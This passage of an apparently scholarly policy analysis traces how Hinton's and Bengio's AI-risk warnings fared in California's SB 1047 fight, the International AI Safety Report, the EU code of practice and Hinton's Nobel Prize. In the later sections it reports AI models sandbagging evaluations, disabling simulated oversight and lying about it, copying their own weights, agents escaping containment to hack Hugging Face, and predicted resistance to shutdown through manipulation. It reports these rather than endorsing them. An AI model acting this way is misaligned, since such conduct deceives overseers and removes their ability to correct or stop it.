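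On the four-level scale, Bengio's testimony therefore reached the first level and probably the second. Blumenthal mentioned him respectfully by name and seems to have borrowed his language about countermeasures. The case for the third level is weaker. Bengio got a hearing through an official invitation, but Blumenthal had planned the series in May and Schumer had chosen his topics by June. There is no evidence that the testimony changed a decision in either country. Romney and his colleagues turned their plan into a bill in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

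## The scientists' campaign for California's SB 1047 in 2024

In August 2024 Hinton and Bengio asked California's leaders to support SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September. Both scientists had backed a specific bill that one person then had to approve or reject, so this is the clearest test of whether their support could change a decision.

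State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, after outlining the idea in September 2023. Its sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it, included the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models that developers made by spending more than $10 million to fine-tune, or further train, a covered model. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027.

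Most of the duties depended on the idea of "critical harm", which a model had to cause or materially enable. There were four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
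- other grave harms to public safety of similar severity.

The third kind of critical harm comes closest to loss of control, but the definition does not mention extinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, described the bill as aimed largely at existential risks. That describes the aims of some supporters better than the bill's text, under which a cyberattack that killed nobody could have counted as a critical harm.

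Before training a covered model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm. Before release, they would have had to assess the danger, and the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have made that judgement themselves, but from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

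The attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that means up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one.

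### The letter and the endorsements

On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig urged Newsom and the leaders of both houses to support the bill (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).

The four stressed how little the bill required, calling it "the bare minimum" and pointing out that companies would not need a licence or permission to train or release a model. Bengio was now citing the absence of licensing as one reason to support the bill, although he had asked the US Senate for licensing a year earlier.

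The four wrote of "catastrophic" risks that might emerge "within years, rather than decades", but did not mention extinction. Some investors had dismissed such dangers as science fiction. In reply, the four appealed to their standing as "some of the experts who understand these systems most" and said they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify testing. They gave no evidence for that probability. They also argued that start-ups would be unaffected and that large companies would not abandon California, but these are business questions, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

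The four gave the letter exclusively to TIME, which introduced them as "renowned professors". On 15 August Bengio (2024) replied by name in Fortune to Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic critic. Hinton said in a statement that nobody, himself included, had predicted how far AI would progress. He called for "legislation with real teeth", which is hard to reconcile with the letter's description of the bill as "remarkably light-touch".

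Senator Scott Wiener used Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements to promote the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, described the two as the most cited AI researchers of all time and the "Godfathers of AI". Wiener added that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, but there is no sign that either Hinton or Bengio drafted it. The general press gave their names less prominence. CalMatters (2024), a news site that covers state politics, listed Elon Musk among the supporters before "frequently-cited AI researcher Yoshua Bengio".

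### The opponents and their reasons

Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection used in the contest that made Hinton's methods famous in 2012. Journalists called her the "godmother of AI". In her own Fortune article, published in early August, she argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also thought the shutdown rule would discourage companies from publishing models openly, which would hurt universities because they depended on such models. She also had a business interest, having recently founded a company, World Labs, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

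The final text partly addressed her objection, because the shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled. But a developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model would not cause critical harm, so her worry about liability had some basis.

Andrew Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography, rather than the underlying technology. LeCun, who had defended open models before the US Senate, agreed. The trade association NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter making the same complaint that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

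This was the main substantive disagreement. If all the harm comes from people misusing AI, a state can punish them and leave developers alone. But Hinton and Bengio feared that a system might itself act against human wishes. In that case the danger begins with the developer, and rules about use come too late. The four professors touched on this when they warned of AI agents that act without human direction, but they spent more of their letter on the bill's modest cost.

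Companies mostly opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Meta opposed it, and so did OpenAI, although its chief executive, Altman, had signed the extinction statement. Amodei's company, Anthropic, judged after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Opposition from Congress came from Wiener's own party. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on the same day as the scientists' letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to in this case. She complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Lofgren thus used the language of extinction against the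 bill, although the scientists had avoided it. Eight members of Congress from California then asked Newsom to oppose the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024).

### The votes and the veto

The state Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, before the professors' August letter. In it, they warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be "a historic mistake". Eight days later Wiener accepted substantial amendments in response to industry. He dropped a proposed new regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The amended bill kept the shutdown, audit and whistleblower rules.

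In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on 19 August, members of Congress acknowledged the changes but still saw "substantial problems". The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day. Early reports gave slightly different totals; Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, for example, put the Assembly vote at 49–15. The scientists had won in the legislature, but opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine.

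Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

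As Wiener noted in his reply, these objections conflict, since the first is that the bill was too narrow and the second that it was too broad. The second is also overstated, because the bill's duties concerned mass casualties and very large losses, not everyday functions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in his newsletter thezvi that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

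Newsom did not name the scientists, but he addressed several of their arguments. He treated the $100 million threshold, which they had presented as a protection for small companies, as the bill's central flaw. They had said that California must act while Congress was gridlocked, and he agreed that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also sided with them against the claim that AI's dangers were science fiction, saying he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

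Hinton and Bengio had offered their confidence as a reason to act, but Newsom rejected their main claim, that experts already knew enough to justify these rules. He wrote that any law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he wanted an analysis of how AI's abilities were developing. The experts he praised were those working with federal and state agencies.

Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the Los Angeles Times headlined its report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The message does not show how much weight he gave to lobbying.

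### Eminent names on both sides

Two winners of the 2018 Turing Award supported the bill, while the third opposed it, as did Li and Ng. A governor who cannot judge a technical dispute himself learns little from this except that experts disagree. That favours the opponents, because doubt is enough reason to wait, while the supporters must convince him that the state should act now.

Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind was also no longer surprising, and in Calvert's model advice gets its weight from surprise. By August 2024 both had been warning about AI for more than a year, so another warning from them was about as predictable as one from Russell, who signed with them. LeCun's opposition was predictable too, since he worked for Meta. Hinton's Nobel Prize might have revived interest in the bill, but the announcement came nine days after the veto.

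The scientists' campaign clearly earned mentions, but its influence on how others described the bill is doubtful. Wiener, Bengio and the letter's signatories all called the bill "light touch", but the phrase is common in lobbying, and the scientists could as easily have picked it up from Wiener. The letter did not put the issue on the formal agenda, because Wiener had done so months earlier. Newsom vetoed the bill, which the scientists had asked him to sign. He did accept that the danger was real, but he probably believed that already, since he had ordered state agencies to study threats from AI in September 2023.

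### SB 53 and what survived

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts for advice on what should replace it. He chose Li, one of the bill's most prominent opponents, and neither of its famous supporters. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended more openness from companies, outside checks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also found that evidence had grown that AI contributes to the risks of weapons and loss of control. Li had helped produce advice that overlapped with much of what the scientists wanted.

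Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, on this advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He had advertised Hinton and Bengio's support in 2024, but they appear to have been much less prominent in this campaign. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, he led instead with the recommendations of experts whom Newsom himself had convened, which made the bill harder for Newsom to reject. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

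Unlike SB 1047, the new bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Most of the provisions carried over from SB 1047 concerned disclosure.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it |
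| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Largest penalty | 10 to 30 per cent of computing cost | $1 million per violation |

Lobbying explains part of the difference, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had also narrowed the group of employees who qualified under the whistleblower rules, which the four professors had singled out for praise.

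New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Hinton and Bengio both supported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

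### The return of the kill switch

After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill listed a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might also have disputed whether that law applied.

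On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system of state-approved auditors. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, including Russell and Lessig, had called it the best-designed model yet. It was easier for the governor to accept than SB 1047, which he had vetoed, because no company has to submit to an audit, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to study mandatory outside checks and "kill switches", the popular name for the shutdown ability required by the bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributed the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents. This fits Kingdon's account of policy better than one based on scientific authority, because the proposal had been available since 2024 and was taken up again when a problem became visible. The scientists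 had helped to keep it respectable in the meantime, but their warnings had not been enough to prevent the veto.

Newsom's administration published an 85-page report in November. He then planned another order so that agencies could prepare for new safety bills before legislators passed them (KQED, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, 2026). As of early December, California still did not require developers to be able to shut down their models.

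## Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

While Bengio was urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, he was chairing an international report that could not recommend any policy. The countries at the Bletchley summit had agreed to support this review of the science, and his team has since produced an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates. The job gave him more influence over what governments read about AI's dangers than any letter or testimony could, but it required him to include the views of experts who thought he was wrong.

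### How the report works

In a notice about the project, the UK government described Bengio as a "Turing Award-winning AI academic" and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The notice did not mention his change of mind about AI risk, although officials knew his views because he had signed the extinction statement and sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules in February 2024. The chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers, content and wording, and appoints the senior advisers. The countries invited to Bletchley, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel. Its members comment on drafts but cannot block them. Those who still disagree at the end can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their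 view. The secretariat, which collects the comments, is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, with some staff at Bengio's institute, Mila.

The rules also require the report to be "neutral on policy issues". Bengio wrote in his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the team had left out policy recommendations "as requested".

The UK government said that bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, had inspired these principles. The main difference is that government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, while no government has a vote on the text of the AI report. Line-by-line approval is slow, but it makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later. Without it, Bengio could publish within about six months of being commissioned and did not have to bargain over the word "extinction", but no government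 has formally accepted anything in the report.

### How the wording changed

The interim report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. They described loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even when the agents are clearly causing harm. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because of its severity. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind.

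The report was cautious about the worst outcomes. It noted that permanently losing control of a system need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Its section on loss of control mentioned extinction only when citing the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which Bengio, the report's chair, had signed, and it added that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The report said that the risk of losing control was contentious because there was so little research on it, and that "the opinions of scientists cannot replace this research".

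In January 2025, the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), moved extinction into the writers' own summary of the danger. They wrote that some experts "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The wording also changed from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". Hinton had joined the senior advisers by then, but there is no sign that he asked for either change.

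The International AI Safety Report described two kinds of loss of control. It could be passive, if people handed decisions to systems that they no longer checked, or active, if a system undermined human oversight. The active kind would require abilities well beyond those of existing systems. A system would also have to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because someone had told it to or because its training had gone wrong. Tests of OpenAI's o1 model had found early versions of several of the relevant abilities. The report concluded that nobody could rule out the rest arriving within several years if AI progress turned out to be extremely rapid, but that they probably would not arrive that soon otherwise.

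OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, after the writers had finished the report. In an added chair's note, Bengio wrote that the trend could have "profound implications for AI risks" and admitted that he had thought one of o3's test results was out of reach.

AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, so the team began to issue updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), was published that October. It described a few experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and misled the evaluators, for example by underperforming. This makes it harder to predict how a system will behave after release, which might raise the risk of losing control of it. The update stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories, and it did not mention extinction. A second update that autumn covered how companies and governments manage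 risks.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full report, published in February 2026, kept the sentence about extinction almost word for word. It tightened the definition of loss of control, so regaining control now had to be "extremely costly or impossible". It also added a third condition, the setting in which people use a system, because an agent with access to cloud computing has far more chances to escape control than a customer service chatbot.

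The International AI Safety Report also described experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. The report used only evidence from before December 2025. OpenAI's agents later hacked Hugging Face, which showed that such behaviour is no longer confined to laboratory tests.

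| Edition | Expert views on how likely loss of control is | Extinction in the discussion of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe | Only in a citation of the 2023 statement |
| January 2025 | Implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe | The worst outcome that "some experts" take seriously |
| October 2025 | No range of views given | Not mentioned |
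| February 2026 | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | The worst outcome that "some experts" take seriously |

The full editions all describe disagreement by contrasting what "some experts" think with what others think, and they seldom give the number of people who hold each view. The 2026 edition cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that catastrophic outcomes are not, but these citations don't show how many experts are on each side. The IPCC gives its terms numerical ranges, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Readers of the AI report can't tell whether "modest" meant 2 per cent or 20, or what evidence had justified rating the risk above "low".

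A minister who read only the executive summaries could also have missed the subject of extinction. The executive summary of each full report has a paragraph on loss of control, but neither paragraph contains the word "extinction".

### What Bengio said in his own name

The first editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of its chair, and Bengio's other statements show why he needed one. Three months after the interim report called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious", he signed the SB 1047 letter, which described catastrophic risks as "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests. The letter also covered misuse, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but their tone is very different. In October 2025, the month of the first update, he signed the statement on superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing it until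 scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

Bengio tried to keep his role as chair separate from his views as a researcher. In a February 2026 interview with Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, he made clear when he was speaking as a researcher. As a researcher, he argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement. Asked whether anyone would solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions in time, he said, "I really don't know."

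This division probably helped the report, because China and the United States would have been unlikely to nominate advisers to a project that demanded a ban. But the division also let governments praise Bengio's report while ignoring what he thought they should do.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The team timed each main edition for one of the summits that followed Bletchley. The interim report came out the week before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* presented it as material for the discussions there. Computer Weekly reported, fairly and without alarm, that the report explored "differing opinions" on extreme risks.

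The first full report appeared on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the AI Action Summit in Paris. In a joint foreword, the French and British technology ministers wrote that the report laid the foundation for "important discussions" at the summit, but most of the discussions there were about other subjects. President Emmanuel Macron promoted French companies and announced about €109 billion of investment in AI. According to a commentary in The Straits Times, talk of risk had moved to "backrooms and side discussions", mainly because of American pressure. Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers, felt that the summit had turned from risk to "commercial opportunities".

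The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The final declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Vance objected to regulation, while the British government later complained that the text was unclear about global governance and contained too little on national security. In an interview quoted in Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

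Bengio's report had been ready on time and the ministers had praised it, but political priorities had changed since Bletchley, and not only in Paris. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, also said less about AI safety and more about prosperity, according to Lawfare.

The second full report was meant for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In its forewords, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power, and his British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about growth and opportunity. Neither mentioned loss of control, although the South Korean minister had raised "autonomous systems exceeding human control" in the 2024 edition. The experimental evidence had grown since then, but the ministers' language had become milder. Bengio did not expect treaties from New Delhi, but he told Transformer that such meetings helped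 countries coordinate informally.

The report had also lost the support of the United States, its most important backer and the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first two editions. According to Bengio, 29 nations nominated members for the 2026 edition, including China but not the United States. He confirmed that the American government had declined to support the report. The four companies all reviewed drafts, so the report kept its access to American expertise.

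Panel members are supposed to promote the report's findings in their own countries, according to the UK government. This can amount to a web page, such as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which names Australia's panel member and the Australian groups that contributed, and describes the report as information "to support informed policymaking".

### The EU's code of practice

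The EU gave loss of control more legal weight than any of the summits did. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risks. One of his deputies was Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 report.

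The Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires companies to always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources it lists include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Companies that sign must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test their models against that standard and withhold any that fail. Signing is voluntary, but it offers the simplest way to show compliance with the Act's binding duties. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused.

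This is the closest Bengio came to shaping a binding rule, and the code includes some of what SB 1047 would have required. He probably had little influence on the list of dangers, because the preamble to the AI Act already mentioned problems of control before work on the code began, and a different group, chaired by the Austrian researcher Matthias Samwald, was responsible for identifying risks. Bengio's group had more scope to affect what companies must do about those risks, but hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners commented on the drafts, so it is hard to credit any particular clause to him.

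### Objections to the report

A sceptic might distrust the International AI Safety Report because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had already signed the extinction statement, especially as he chooses the writers and decides the wording. In 2026 the International AI Safety Report also described an approach from his own research, AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, as a possible safeguard. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, takes this approach.

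The International AI Safety Report is consistently more cautious in its claims than Bengio is, which is the best reply to any suggestion that he used it to campaign. Even the pages on loss of control would be difficult to read as campaigning. Bengio also appointed people who doubt the more dramatic claims about AI, including Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor as a writer. They do not necessarily endorse every section, since the chair has the last word.

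The choice of evidence is harder to defend. AI companies carry out much of the research on whether models could escape control. The January 2025 edition has a table of abilities that might let a system undermine its overseers, and four of the five works cited for it came largely from companies. The writers disclose this with asterisks, but the evidence is still not independent. Companies may benefit from making their models look powerful, as critics of the extinction statement argued, although a finding that a company's own model deceives its testers is an unlikely way to promote it.

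The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks". Judging by page numbers in the tables of contents, loss of control grew from about 11 per cent of the chapter on risks to about 15 per cent. Bengio and colleagues explained that they wanted to complement a new UN scientific panel, which would take a broader view. This division of labour makes sense if governments read both. Margaret Mitchell and others who think that distant dangers distract from present ones may not be reassured, although the chapter still covers fraud, deepfakes, jobs and people's dependence on AI companions.

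Another complaint is that governments welcome the report and carry on as before. Bengio partly agreed. He told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". In his defence, governments had asked for a report without recommendations. So an official who reads the 2026 section on loss of control learns that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain", but must still work out how.

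### How much difference Bengio made

The report easily reaches the first of the four levels, since ministers from four countries have written forewords to it. The evidence that it reaches the second is weak, because those ministers did not repeat the report's language about extinction.

The report's strongest claim to influence is that it kept loss of control in the official papers of three summits, two of which had hosts with other priorities. Bengio deserves some of the credit, because a chair with less standing might not have recruited so many governments and critics. But the Bletchley Declaration had already named "issues of control" among the risks of frontier AI, so any chair would have had to cover the subject.

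On the fourth level, no government has cited the report as its reason for a decision it would not otherwise have taken. The EU code is a better candidate, though it was a separate project with its own legal basis.

The report may also become less important. The UN's panel published its first report in 2026, in time for a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings. In February 2026, Bengio's report still had a British secretariat, which the UK government had agreed a year earlier to provide until the participating countries found it a permanent international home.

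## The Nobel Prize and Turing Award as platforms

On 8 October 2024, nine days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield, a Princeton professor. Both had used ideas from physics to build neural networks. Hopfield's could store and reconstruct patterns, and Hinton's could find features in data by itself. Hinton already had the Turing Award and his warnings were famous, so this case mostly tests how much another prize could add to his influence.

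### What he said as a laureate

Hinton joined the Academy's press conference by phone from a California hotel. According to Reuters' *Nobel prize in physics goes to machine learning pioneers* (2024), he said people had "no experience of what it's like to have things smarter than us". He expected AI to be wonderful for health care, but worried that his work might lead to systems more intelligent than people "that eventually take control".

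Hinton was more specific in a telephone interview that day, published in the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He spoke of an "existential threat" and thought researchers had only the next few years to work out whether people could deal with it. He said governments should force large companies to spend much more on safety research. At his university's press conference, reported in the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he added that companies should have to supply the computing power for that research. When he left Google, he had been unable to say what form controls should take, but he now had a modest request that officials could act on.

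In the telephone interview, Hinton said he hoped the award would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He was thinking of linguists who deny that chatbots understand language, not of ministers who doubt that AI could end humanity. The interview's introduction describes his answer more broadly, as a hope that people would take his fears more seriously.

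On 6 December Hinton gave the interview published as the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would become smarter than people within about 4 to 19 years. He could think of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and said evolution had "put a lot of work" into that. He called people "crazy" if they were sure that all would be well or sure that machines would take over. He also wished he had worried about the threat sooner.

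Four days later he spoke at the Nobel banquet. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* prints the speech, which is about 250 words long. Hinton divided it almost equally between the benefits of AI, its misuse, and the "longer term existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. He said that companies seeking quick profits would not put safety first and that such beings were "no longer science fiction". He asked governments for "urgent and forceful attention" to misuse, such as surveillance and new viruses. His only request about the existential threat was for urgent research. He did not use the word "extinction" in the speech or in either interview.

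Hinton told BetaKit that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, but the official citation mentions only discoveries and inventions. At the award ceremony, however, the chair of the Nobel Foundation, Astrid Söderbergh Widding, recalled the atomic bomb and warned of the "unimaginable consequences" that AI might bring.

### How the press reported the prize

Most early reports led with the science. DW's *Nobel Prize* (2024) and Reuters both opened with the research, although Reuters quoted Hinton's fear of machines "getting out of control" before explaining what either man had discovered. The Associated Press seems to have given the danger more prominence as the day went on. ABC News' *Nobel Prize in physics awarded to two scientists for machine learning discoveries* mentions only the science in its first sentence. ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win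 the Nobel Prize in physics*, probably a later version, adds in its first sentence that machine learning "creates new threats for humanity".

The next day, The Independent's headline put the warning before the prize: *Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI’s growing danger after Nobel Prize win* (Coates, 2024). The article listed cyber-attacks, fake videos and political interference as dangers, but not human extinction. Fortune's headline, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm* (Confino, 2024), gave his two roles equal weight.

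News coverage of Hinton's Nobel banquet speech focused on his warning about AI. BetaKit's headline was about corporate greed, while *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech* (Hemmadi, 2024) emphasized the existential threat. Deschamps (2024) of The Canadian Press mentioned "the end of humanity".

The prize gave Hinton two more occasions to warn a worldwide audience, including readers who didn't follow AI. It also gave AI good publicity. A day after the physics prize, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for using AI to model proteins. GZERO Media wrote that the recognition could encourage further AI research.

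### Labels, invitations and meetings

Hinton's access to politicians changed less than his title did.

| | Before October 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | "Godfather of AI", Turing Award winner | "Godfather of AI", Nobel laureate, sometimes both prizes |
| Requests to speak | One every two minutes in early May 2023, by his own account | A "torrent", according to his university |
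| American politicians | Sanders, Ossoff, Schumer's office, the White House | Sanders again, and a briefing for senators in September 2026 |
| Other governments | Trudeau, Vestager, British ministers and advisers | The Communist Party secretary of Shanghai |

Hinton had already held the Turing Award for four years when officials began calling him in May 2023, so the award can't explain why they called then. It did give reporters a quick way to establish his expertise. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked for advice*, Royle (2023) called him "Turing award-winning" and named Senator Bernie Sanders among those seeking his advice. The Nobel Prize established his expertise for people who had never heard of the Turing Award.

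Hinton's Nobel Prize probably mattered more with the public than with politicians, many of whom had already sought him out. According to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*, strangers asked him for selfies, and a flight attendant announced his presence over the intercom. Guido Imbens, who won the economics prize in 2021, told Stanford (2025) that the award changes how people outside academia treat a laureate.

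Senator Bernie Sanders is the best example of a politician drawing on Hinton's Nobel Prize. The two appeared together at Georgetown University on 18 November 2025, and the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders and 'Godfather of AI' to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, also called Hinton a Nobel laureate. The summary of the event by Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy covers jobs, deepfakes and who controls AI, and does not mention extinction. But in a later interview, reported in Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*, Sanders cited the "Nobel Prize winner of AI" to argue that the "science fiction fear" of machines running the world was no longer so outrageous. Hinton had said much the same at the Nobel banquet. "Science fiction" is too common a phrase to prove that Sanders borrowed it, but he clearly used Hinton's prize to make the idea respectable.

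### The visit to Shanghai

The most notable new invitation came from China, where Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts on 24 July 2025, before the World AI Conference. The Shanghai government's official account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), listed both of Hinton's prizes and reported that the visitors had praised the city's progress, but did not mention machines taking control.

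Two days later Hinton spoke about that in his keynote, which *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) summarises. He expected AI agents to seek more control and, as Bengio had warned the US Senate, to resist being switched off. He said people wouldn't be able to switch off agents much cleverer than themselves, because the agents would talk them out of it as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either train it not to kill or get rid of it. Hinton thought nobody could get rid of AI.

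He proposed that each country do its own research on keeping AI from taking over and share the results. He thought governments would cooperate on this because none of them wants to lose control to machines. That is plausible, but governments also want to be ahead of each other. When Sanders later held an event with two Chinese experts, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Pekingnology.

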